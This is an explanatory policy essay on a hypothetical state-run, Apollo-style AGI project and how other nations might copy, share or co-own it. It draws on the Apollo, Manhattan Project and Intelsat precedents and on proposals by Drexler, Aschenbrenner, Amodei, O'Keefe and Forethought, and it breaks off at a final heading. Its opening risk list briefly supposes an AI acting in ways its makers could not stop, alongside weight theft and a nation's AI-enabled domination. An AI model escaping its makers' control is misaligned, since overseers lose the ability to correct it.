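# A peaceful nation's Apollo-style AI project, and whether other nations could share in it

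## What an Apollo-style AI project would be

An Apollo-style AI project is a large, openly announced, civilian and state-funded effort to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as skilled people. It is named after the Apollo programme, which landed American astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. In this scenario, the state furthest ahead in building advanced AI (the leading nation) has no wish to conquer anyone. It hires the best researchers it can find and builds AGI first.

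Other states would then want to know whether they could copy the AI and, if they could not or chose not to, whether they could still benefit from it, for example through cheap access or a share of the profits. Both they and the leading nation would also want to know how copying and sharing would each affect the risks. Four risks matter most. The AI might behave in ways that its makers neither intended nor could stop (accident). A state that feared being left behind might attack (war). Criminals or governments might use the AI to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon (misuse). The leading nation, or a few people inside it, might use the AI to rule everyone else (domination). If many states copied the AI, no single state could easily dominate the rest, but more people could misuse or mishandle it.

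### Who builds AI now, and some terms

At present, companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Most of these companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their nearest Chinese rivals are companies too. To train a model, a company runs enormous quantities of data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. The weights are stored as a very large computer file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without further help from the company that trained it. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others guard them closely. A state that stole the weights of the first AGI would need only somewhere to run them, without the factories, engineers and years of tests it would have needed to build a Moon rocket from stolen blueprints.

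Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, and it is often counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A project's lead is how far ahead of the next one it is, usually measured in months. The lead matters for safety as well as for prestige. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that being well ahead is attractive mainly because a developer without close competitors could slow down, or pause for a few months, at a dangerous moment. By this Forethought means the passage from AGI to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. That passage might come quickly once AI systems do AI research themselves.

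### Apollo and the Manhattan Project

President John F. Kennedy set Apollo's goal publicly on 25 May 1961, when he told Congress that the United States should send an American safely to the Moon before the decade was out (NASA, *The Decision to Go to the Moon*). Six weeks earlier the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first human in space, and Kennedy was under great pressure to catch up.

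A civilian agency, NASA, ran the programme, but companies did most of the work. A NASA spokesperson quoted in ClearanceJobs' *How government contractors helped send a man to the moon* (2019) counted 33,200 federal employees and 377,000 contractors in the mid-1960s, so contractors made up more than 90% of the workforce. The Saturn rockets alone involved several large prime contractors and more than 250 subcontractors, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, and the number of purchases and contracts that NASA handled grew from about 44,000 in 1960 to just under 300,000 in 1965. An AI project would probably look similar. Forethought proposes that even an international project should contract the development out to one or more existing companies, and expects some of the best researchers to be reluctant to work for a government. The project might therefore hire these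 researchers by signing a contract with their employers.

The usual alternative model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a similar programme for AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that this would be a strategic mistake and that Apollo was the better model. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither has an obvious reason to oppose military work.

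The Army ran the Manhattan Project in great secrecy, and the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Chessen and Martell think that this kind of secrecy would put AGI in the hands of a few people and make the public distrust it, much as nuclear power suffered from its association with the bomb. They also fear that it would start a militarised race with China, which the United States might lose because China is very good at building power stations and data centres on a huge scale.

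Chessen and Martell base these points on the view that AGI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that the country that uses it most widely will win. They reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" whose existence settles the contest. Their view seems right if AI improves gradually, but much less secure if AGI leads to superintelligence within months, because the first state to get there might then gain an advantage that other countries could not offset, however widely they later adopted the technology. Forethought takes that possibility seriously enough to warn that countries outside the first project risk losing all power over their future. Much of the choice between the two models depends on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

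Apollo is also a less exact fit than its advocates suggest. The Congressional Research Service compared Apollo and the Manhattan Project with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which observers generally regard as less successful. It noted that the two earlier programmes each had one clear goal, whereas energy research had several that sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for the Moon rocket and the bomb, whereas new energy technology had to sell on the open market. AGI falls somewhere in between on both counts. Its arrival would be harder to recognise than a Moon landing, and the draft treaty in Forethought's note leaves an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when a system counts as AGI. AI already has many private buyers. The programme that Chessen and Martell describe has at least as much in common with the energy research as with Apollo,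 since it includes support for education, small businesses, data infrastructure, energy supply and alternative lines of research. The scenario here is narrower and keeps Apollo's openness, civilian control and single technical goal.

### How far an Apollo-sized budget would go

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to Dreier, who in *A new accounting for Apollo* rebuilt the figures year by year from old budget documents. (The lower totals of about $20 billion that often appear leave out buildings, salaries and other indirect costs.) After inflation this comes to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, by the reckoning in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

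Chessen and Martell say that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each consumed about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) annually, which they equate with $100 billion today. But according to the Congressional Research Service, 0.4% was each programme's share in its peak year. Apollo's average share was roughly half that. By Dreier's numbers, the whole programme would have cost $641 billion if it had taken up the same share of the economy in 2019. Spread over fourteen fiscal years, that is about $46 billion a year, or a little over 0.2% of a GDP of some $21 trillion. The US economy has since grown past $30 trillion, so a peak Apollo year would now cost about $120 billion and an average one about $65 billion. The $100 billion figure is therefore reasonable for one of the expensive years but too high as an average for the whole programme.

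Private spending on computing now far exceeds either amount. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and they spent more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter. The year's total is about six times a peak Apollo year at today's scale, and more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Moon programme.

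The comparison somewhat overstates what the companies could put into a single AI project. Part of the money pays for ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and the rest is divided among four competing firms. But Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, and even a modest share of the four firms' total would match an Apollo-sized government budget. In the 1960s no American company was trying to reach the Moon on its own, and NASA's money largely determined how fast the country got there. A government that spent $100 billion a year on AI would be one of several large spenders, and its spending alone would not guarantee it a lead.

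An Apollo-style AI project would have to add something that companies lack. Forethought suggests that governments could promise years ahead to buy very large numbers of chips, commission power plants, and waive the planning and environmental rules that hold up data centres. It also proposes that the project fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. On current trends, it notes, the largest single run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A project that funded even larger runs would be much bigger than Apollo.

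Spending on an AGI project would also differ from Apollo's in having no natural end. Apollo's costs peaked about three years before the first landing and then fell, and by 1973 NASA could tell Congress that the programme had met its objectives and needed no more money. Once an AGI existed, the state would still have to pay for the compute to run it, and how much there was to share would depend on how much it ran.

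### What the United States shared and what it held back

The United States shared Apollo's science openly. It published the results, lent Moon rock to foreign laboratories and gave small pieces of it to foreign governments. It was far more careful with rockets, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead. In a January 1964 report to President Lyndon Johnson, NASA described space technology as "in some measure interchangeable" with technology of military interest. The report recommended releasing scientific results openly and fully protecting anything with military potential.

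The United States was still willing to give some help to several European states that were trying to develop their own rocket in the 1960s through the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO). A White House memorandum, Rostow's *U. S. Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (1966), offered them places in NASA training seminars, the use of NASA test facilities, easier export licences and, case by case, technology from the American Atlas rocket. The Europeans could not use the help for nuclear missiles or for communications satellites outside the systems that Washington backed, and they needed American permission to pass it on to other countries. The United States would also sell them launches, much as AI companies now sell access to a model over the internet while keeping the weights to themselves.

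What the United States was willing to share also changed over time. NASA at first offered Western Europe a part in building the Space Shuttle and full responsibility for a "space tug" to carry people and equipment to higher orbits. By the summer of 1972, the offer had shrunk to Spacelab, a laboratory that fitted into the Shuttle's cargo bay (Krige 2011, *NASA*). *Impediments to international cooperation in space*, from American Foreign Relations, reports that some officials at NASA, and even more at the State Department, had long feared that any serious partnership would give away technical knowledge that only the United States had.

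### Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon expedition

The boldest offer to share Apollo went to the United States' rival, the Soviet Union. On 20 September 1963 Kennedy, in his *Address Before the 18th General Assembly of the United Nations*, asked why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and proposed a joint expedition. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good", as Smith (1963) reported in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. Kennedy had already raised the idea privately with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961.

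Kennedy's offer of a joint mission nearly cost him the programme at home. Legislators had funded Apollo as a race, and some saw little reason to keep funding it as a shared project. Kennedy had not warned Congress, and The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes bewilderment in Washington. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on manned space flight, told his staff that he would "just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas". A House appropriations subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion, against the $5.7 billion that Kennedy had requested.

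Kennedy persisted, and on 12 November he ordered NASA to prepare proposals for working with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings (White House, *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters*, 1963). He was assassinated ten days later. Johnson endorsed NASA's plan the following March, in a White House memorandum of the same title (1964), but by then Moscow had lost interest. Khrushchev's son later wrote that his father had been generally receptive, that he had no personal relationship with Johnson, and that the Soviet rocket forces firmly opposed the idea. This is one family member's recollection, and historians have yet to work through the relevant Soviet archives. The timing of the Soviet commitment is better established. The Space Review dates the decision to make a crewed landing a national priority to 3 August 1964, so the Soviet Union had not formally entered the race when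 Kennedy offered to call it off in his speech almost a year earlier.

NASA's report to Johnson argued that a side far ahead in the Moon race would have little interest in exchanging information about landing sites, because it had nothing to gain. If the two sides were close, the same information might decide the race, and either might prefer to keep it to itself. A nation leading in AI could have the same reasons not to share, whether its lead is long or short.

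### Three meanings of "peaceful"

Calling the leading nation peaceful can mean that the state seeks no conquest, that its project has civilian aims such as medicine or cheap energy, or that rival states believe both of these things. Rivals decide whether to race, steal or attack based on what they believe about the state's intentions and the project's aims, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

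A state can have peaceful intentions and aims and still not be believed. Suppose the leading nation wants nothing from its neighbours and trains its AI to discover drugs. A rival's defence ministry sees new data centres, a growing lead, and a system that could probably plan cyberattacks as well as it designs molecules. The ministry cannot inspect the leading nation's intentions, and it knows the next election may bring in a government with different ones. It may reasonably prepare for the worst, even though the leading nation has done nothing wrong.

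Apollo gave its rivals plenty of grounds for such suspicion. Its official goals included American "preeminence in space". The Space Review discusses a 1964 paper on Kennedy's offer by Alton Frye, a RAND Corporation analyst, who wrote that the American space programme served primarily "the interests of national and international security". Washington also used the word "peaceful" loosely. SpaceNews' *National Space Policy* commits the United States to using space for peaceful purposes, then states that such purposes allow activities in pursuit of national security. Even allies had doubts. A European report on ELDO charged that an American offer of cooperation was really meant to protect an American monopoly in communications satellites, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* instructed diplomats to rebut the charge.

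Chessen and Martell hope that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific endeavour would lower the risk of conflict with China. It might help a little, but Chinese officials may doubt it because the same article speaks of American "AI dominance" and counts stronger national security among the project's goals. NASA's planners in 1964 expected less from words. They wanted each side to begin by handing over data from past flights, which the other could partly check against independent sources, and to move on to future plans only after that. Checking would be harder with AI. Any country with a good tracking station could follow a spacecraft to the Moon, but a model runs inside a closed building, and the same chips can switch from hospital work to military work within a day.

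## The case for one nation building it first and sharing afterwards

A leading nation that cannot prove its good intentions may still be the best available builder of AGI. People who hold this view believe that somebody will build AGI whatever others decide. They want a careful, peaceful state to build it first and share the benefits once the most dangerous period is over.

Before modern AI, the American engineer Eric Drexler made this argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), mainly about nanotechnology, meaning molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He also applied it to AI, because he expected AI systems to build better AI systems and so quickly multiply a state's military power. He called whoever developed such technology first the "leading force".

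Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead, work as openly as they safely could, threaten no country's control of its own territory, and offer the Soviets a part in the work. He arrived at this plan by ruling out the alternatives. If some researchers gave up the work, others would carry on. If a democracy banned it, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide ban would be almost impossible to negotiate, because the research advances in small, useful steps with no obvious place to stop, and inspectors could not see software. Enforcing a ban by war would mean conquering countries with nuclear weapons. A balance of power had kept some sort of peace since 1945, but Drexler thought that with these technologies a lag of a single day could be fatal. A secret crash programme would leak, and might frighten the Soviet Union into attacking while it still could.

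An argument that works by rejecting the alternatives fails if even one of them is workable. Drexler's case against a ban has weakened the most over time. He worried about a hacker in a basement, but today's frontier models are trained in huge data centres full of chips that very few companies can make. A limit on AI would still be hard to agree on, but inspectors could at least examine the data centres and chips.

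### From pooled resources to an offer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project* (2024) that the leading American AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily into one national effort, and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He would also bring in allies: Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other democracies for their industry.

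Suppose, for illustration, that four companies in the leading nation can each use 100,000 chips for their largest training run, and that the best foreign rival can use 80,000. Each company has 1.25 times the rival's compute, and merging them would raise that to five times. If developers normally quadruple their largest runs every year, the merger would add about a year to the nation's lead. This gain comes only once, however, and the rival can merge its own companies in reply. A single project might also use all its chips on a mistaken idea that one of four competitors would have avoided.

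The project must then keep its lead, which it would lose at once if a rival stole the weights. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and he thinks this alone justifies a government project. His other main reason is that he does not want a chief executive or a charity's board in charge of what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He trusts courts, constitutions and officers who refuse unlawful orders more than the internal rules of a young company. This is a fair criticism of the companies but a less convincing defence of governments, since the same technology might let a government do without those officers.

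The lead is valuable because it gives the project time to develop defences. Drexler wanted one because he thought a dangerous self-copying machine would be far simpler to design than a defence against it, much as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. For a period, the weapon would therefore be possible and the defence would not, and the world would be safer if nobody but a careful builder could make either. He hoped to shorten this period with automated engineering. If machines could design a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would allow a million years' worth of human work on defences. Aschenbrenner's list of defensive work is more practical and includes protecting power grids and military networks from superhuman hackers, and finding countermeasures to engineered diseases.

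The project could also use its lead to take the kind of pause Forethought has in mind, since a single national project would have only foreign competitors to worry about. In an example from Aschenbrenner, tests suggest that the next system may not be safe, and a three-month pause would help settle the matter, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The project could take the three months if it had a secure one-year lead, but it probably would not if it had, or believed it had, a lead of only two months. The safety benefit therefore depends on how large the lead is, how well the project can measure it, and whether the effort to gain it makes rivals speed up.

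The last step is an offer to other countries, usually modeled on President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Eisenhower promised to spread peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and his speech helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Aschenbrenner proposes that the leading nation share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up building their own, make safety commitments, and accept limits on uses that could serve a military purpose.

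Drexler had already explained why such an offer might work. People who can get a technology's useful products cheaply and in a safe form have less reason to steal the technology or develop it themselves. He thought this would work only for a time, since some people would want the power for its own sake, but the leading force could use that time to finish its defences.

Sharing afterwards, rather than from the start, also lets the builder test the system first and learn more about which parts of it are dangerous. But the other countries must wait with only a promise, while the nation that made it becomes steadily more powerful. Drexler expected the leading force to use its strength to make sure that no opponent caught up, which is hard to do while behaving in the unthreatening way he wanted.

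### Who would receive the benefits

Proposals of this kind differ a good deal in what they offer other countries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published two. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. Meanwhile, the coalition would distribute the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until even its opponents were better off giving up the contest. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) is more specific. It proposes that coalition members share chips and chip-making equipment freely, defend one another, and speed up the spread of AI's economic benefits, for instance by agreeing on common rules for approving new medicines. Each member would remain sovereign. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they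 met the coalition's standards, which include not using AI for repression.

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, formerly of OpenAI, sets out the most detailed bargain, in which states would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits, with the countries that gain most paying for programmes that help the rest, especially poorer ones. And they would act together, mainly through chip export controls, to stop countries outside the agreement from building dangerous systems.

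The commitments support each other. The shared benefits compensate countries for accepting the restrictions, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting countries that regulate. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and models. That threat was credible when O'Keefe wrote because the United States and its allies supplied more than 90% of the value in the chip supply chain. He noted that China was trying to build its own chip industry, and the threat will weaken if China succeeds.

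| Proposal | Who builds the AI | What foreigners are to get | What they must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | The leading democracies, with a role for the Soviet Union if it accepts | Cheap products and safe, limited versions of the technology | Nothing specific |
| Aschenbrenner | A US government project, with companies and allies | Peaceful benefits and a promise of no attack, even for non-democracies | Build no superintelligence, accept safety rules and limits on military uses |
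| Amodei (2024) | A coalition of democracies, working with companies | A growing share of the benefits | Support the coalition and stop competing with it |
| Amodei (2026) | The same, with each state sovereign | Chips, mutual defence and economic benefits for members | Meet the coalition's standards and reject AI-powered repression |
| O'Keefe | Mainly private companies under national regulation | Cheap access to models, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and help to stop its spread |
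| Chessen and Martell | A civilian US programme | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Chessen and Martell's proposal is the one that most resembles Apollo, and it promises other countries the least. They want AGI that reflects American values and broadly benefits Americans, and the uses they have in mind, such as personalised education and better health care, are for people in the United States. Their programme would include careful diplomacy with China, but only to avoid a dangerous escalation. Other countries might still benefit by buying the products or reading the published results, as they did with the research behind Apollo. But a government would need to offer them more than that to persuade them to stop their own projects.

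O'Keefe's plan offers foreigners a great deal, but he thinks it probably works best if private companies do most of the building and governments regulate them. In an Apollo-style project, the state would build the AI itself and have to regulate its own work, which O'Keefe expects states to do less well than regulating companies. The leading nation would be asking other countries to accept safety rules that no independent body enforced on the leader. It could address this by letting in foreign inspectors. Drexler suggested something similar for his automated defences, with other nations inspecting enough of the key designs and components to learn what a system would and would not do, but not how to make one.

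The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than it sounds. O'Keefe admits that some people in poorer countries feel the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology have fallen short of their aims. He would therefore let the receiving countries take the lead in saying what they want, but he warns against handing over assets that a country could keep after leaving the agreement, such as chips or model weights. These aims conflict, because the countries that most want independence will ask for the assets that are hardest to take back.

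Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei's 2026 essay, makes a different complaint, that he repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely drops the institutional lesson of the nuclear age when he turns to international politics. The complaint has some force. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start, whereas Amodei's coalition begins with friendly countries and hopes to win over or outcompete the rest. His best answer is that a rival will bargain more seriously once it sees that it cannot win. That may be so, but the rival may also try harder not to lose, particularly if the coalition openly seeks military superiority.

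Once allies contribute chips and researchers, they are likely to ask for a say in the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs together. Access to advanced chips would be a main reason to join. Such a partnership is quite different from one nation building alone.

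### Hiring the best researchers

The scenario assumes that the leading nation can hire whomever it wants, which it could not do on ordinary government pay. The main US civil-service pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, while in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few leading AI researchers packages worth $100 million or more over several years. Those offers were exceptional, but even ordinary pay at the top AI companies is several times what a senior official earns.

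These salaries would still be small compared with the cost of the whole project. Aschenbrenner expects the core research team to number a few hundred. Paying 300 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $3 billion, or 3% of a $100 billion annual budget. Even at $100 million each, they would cost $30 billion, or 30% of that budget. The politics would be harder, because Congress would have to let a government scientist earn many times as much as the president, and colleagues on the normal pay scale might object.

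Contracting, which supplied most of Apollo's workforce, would avoid most of this, because the companies would set the salaries. Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. He expects the companies to be free to sell civilian products once the dangerous period has passed, which would give them a commercial reason to take part. He points out that Boeing built bombers for the Air Force before using the technology in the 707 airliner.

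Even with a contract, the government might have to compensate the company and its staff if it kept the best model off the market for two years. Much of a researcher's pay at an AI company is in shares, which are valuable because investors expect the company to sell its models. Some researchers would leave anyway. Aschenbrenner's security measures include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a secure government facility and less freedom to quit. Someone who can earn a fortune elsewhere has little reason to accept those conditions unless they believe in the project.

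Security rules would also exclude many of the best candidates. The United States generally reserves security clearances for its own citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners with rare skills. Yet many leading researchers at American AI companies grew up abroad, and China is one of the largest sources. Some have become citizens, but even they may have parents or siblings in China, which makes vetting slower and rejection more likely. A project that applied the usual rules strictly would lose part of the talent that gave the country its lead, and some of that talent might work for its rivals instead.

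The government could relax the rules by speeding up citizenship, or by requiring clearance only for people with access to the weights and the most important research secrets and letting everyone else work in the open. This would be easier for an Apollo-style project than for a Manhattan-style one, because an Apollo-style project does not need to hide its existence or general aims. It would still need to protect the weights, and the researchers who most need access to them are often the ones the government would most want to hire.

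The Manhattan Project employed foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. But he and many other émigrés had left Europe because of fascism, and they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. A French or Indian researcher today has no comparable reason to want the United States to dominate the world, and a Chinese researcher may have strong reasons not to want it. Some would still join for the science, the computing power or the money, or because they thought a Chinese victory would be worse, but we can only guess how many would refuse.

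A promise to share the benefits would help the project recruit foreign scientists, provided it came before hiring began. "Come and help to cure diseases everywhere" is a better invitation to them than "come and secure American dominance". A researcher who took the promise seriously might also want it in the contract or in law, since the staff will have less influence later. Aschenbrenner expects AI to have taken over most of the research by the time superintelligence arrives, and staff resignations would then do little to slow the project.

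### How near the United States is to such a project

By early October 2026 the United States had no national project to build AGI, although the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended in 2024 that it start one. Several US programmes and announcements had narrower aims.

The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national effort. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to speed up scientific discovery. It does not direct the government to build AGI, and it leaves the frontier companies as separate competitors.

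KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of several of those companies met Trump and signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement to have their work reviewed internally and by outsiders. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). The signatories did not agree to merge their companies or share chips.

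On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is a panel of officials, although Trump compared it with the Space Force. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Its report would therefore be due around the beginning of February 2027. Its tasks include reviewing how companies report hacks and other incidents, and there is no sign that it will build anything.

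A review panel can still grow into something larger. Aschenbrenner notes that the American atomic bomb programme began in 1939 with an advisory committee and $6,000 for Fermi's research, and became a full-scale effort only in December 1941. He expected a government AGI project to take shape in 2027 or 2028. That forecast could still prove right, but there is little evidence for it so far, because the US government has chosen to help companies build AI rather than build it itself.

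Clayton accepts the first half of the build-then-share argument, that America should build first. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, adding that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks on behalf of the American people. He has also rejected calls for a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. He did not say what those countries would receive if America won.

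The administration's current AI policy towards foreigners is mostly to sell them American technology. In September 2025 the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan described success in AI as a matter of market share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He wanted the world to run on American chips and models, and cited an agreement under which Gulf partners would build data centres aligned with the United States and buy American chips. Such sales benefit only customers who can pay, and the seller can change the terms. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Amodei had published his proposal for sharing AI's benefits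 across a coalition the day before.

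## The case for several nations owning it from the start

When the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, foreign governments had no vote in the decision. Countries waiting for a leading nation to share AGI would be in the same position, with far more at stake. Some people therefore want several nations to own the project and have votes in it before there is anything to share.

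The argument is that other countries have more bargaining power before AGI is built than after. During the project, the leading nation needs their chips, chip-making machines, researchers and money, and wants them not to attack its data centres. Once it has AGI, it may need very little from them. Its government could then break a promise to share with almost no consequences, and so could a later government that had never made the promise. If other countries were part-owners from the start, they would already have votes and a legal claim on the profits. The leading nation could still ignore them, but only by openly breaking a treaty.

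*Thoughts on AGI and world government* takes this argument to its extreme. If superintelligence gave the first project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all other states, the project's governing board might end up governing the world, because it would by default control how the AI systems behaved. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) concludes that a coalition of democracies should build AGI under explicitly temporary rules and offer large benefits and credible assurances to the countries outside it.

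William MacAskill, the philosopher behind much of this work, also thinks that a coalition is less likely than a single country to turn authoritarian. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine leaders has an independent 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator. The risk with a single nation is then 10%, while the chance that at least five of the nine leaders want to be dictators is about one in 1,100. The real chances are not independent, since democracies can turn authoritarian at the same time and for the same reasons. The argument also assumes that the leaders' votes count equally. If one country holds a majority of the votes, its leader decides, whatever the median leader wants.

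### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

MacAskill's preferred precedent is Intelsat, the consortium that set up the first worldwide network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat began alongside Apollo. In his May 1961 speech to Congress, Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system as well as a Moon landing.

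The United States could have built the system alone. It had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, seven years before the Soviet Union launched one and sixteen years before France and Germany did. In 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money, and ordered the first satellite before any other country signed on.

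Washington decided to share the network for its own reasons. Its allies had hardly asked it to, and it committed itself before consulting them. Officials wanted a quick success in space to counter the Soviet ones. They also wanted to reach developing countries before those countries turned to Moscow, and to draw them away from their former colonial rulers. The likely alternative was a system owned by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries because most traffic ran between the United States and Europe. A network that Washington had visibly imposed would have been poor propaganda. The United States also needed some consent from other countries, because they had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

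The United States kept the first round of negotiations small. American officials avoided the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delay and demands for one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

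The interim agreements of August 1964 gave each member votes according to its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1%, helped by a rule that also counted long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least some Europeans. On budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

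In return for their capital, members got the satellite service, a share of the profits, and free access to all inventions and technical data. Companies from member countries could win contracts in proportion to what their country had invested, but only if their price and quality were competitive. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered the globe in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet Union did not set up its rival system, Intersputnik, until 1971, and it remained small.

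The United States also protected Intelsat from competition by its own partners. In 1965 it barred communications satellites outside the system from launching on American soil. A year later it attached a condition to its rocket help for ELDO that had the same effect, so the Europeans who suspected Washington of guarding a monopoly had good reason.

The Europeans had accepted the 1964 terms partly because the agreements obliged the United States to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% regardless of how much the United States used the system, ended COMSAT's management of it by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional networks. The United States had held a majority and agreed to give it up, which is the best evidence in this history for shared ownership. That evidence is weaker than it looks,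 though, because all sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States had bargained for control during the years when control mattered most to it, and had tried to extend that period.

Competition ended the arrangement. Intelsat lost business to domestic satellites from the 1970s, to regional systems in the 1980s and to fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its rules required it to charge every country the same, so when competition forced down its prices in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor ones too. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to gain influence. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

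### Where the comparison with AI fails

Intelsat's renegotiation would be the hardest part of its history for an AGI project to repeat. If AI systems took over AI research, the leading nation's advantage might grow every month, and its partners would have less to offer in the second round of talks than in the first. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

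Military use is another difficulty. The armed forces built their own satellites for classified work and left Intelsat to carry telephone calls and television. An AGI project could not divide its work this way, because the same model would serve both military and civilian purposes. Export law made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information from American military systems. Free access to inventions is therefore the Intelsat term least likely to survive in an AGI project. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access to a few founders and limited access to everyone else.

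Governments also owned more of the technology in the 1960s. They had paid for much of the early research, and the US government controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite. Today companies own nearly all the AI chips, so a government would have to bring its country's companies into the project before it could offer other nations a share.

Other differences make an agreement easier to reach. The expected profits are so much larger that a few percent could satisfy a country that would have demanded a much larger share of Intelsat. The United States also depends more on its allies now, because it needs advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan and the machines that print them from ASML in the Netherlands. This gives the allies a better chance of decent terms, but it may slow the talks, since the Europeans settled quickly in 1964 partly because they had no alternative.

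### Nine founders and 52% for the United States

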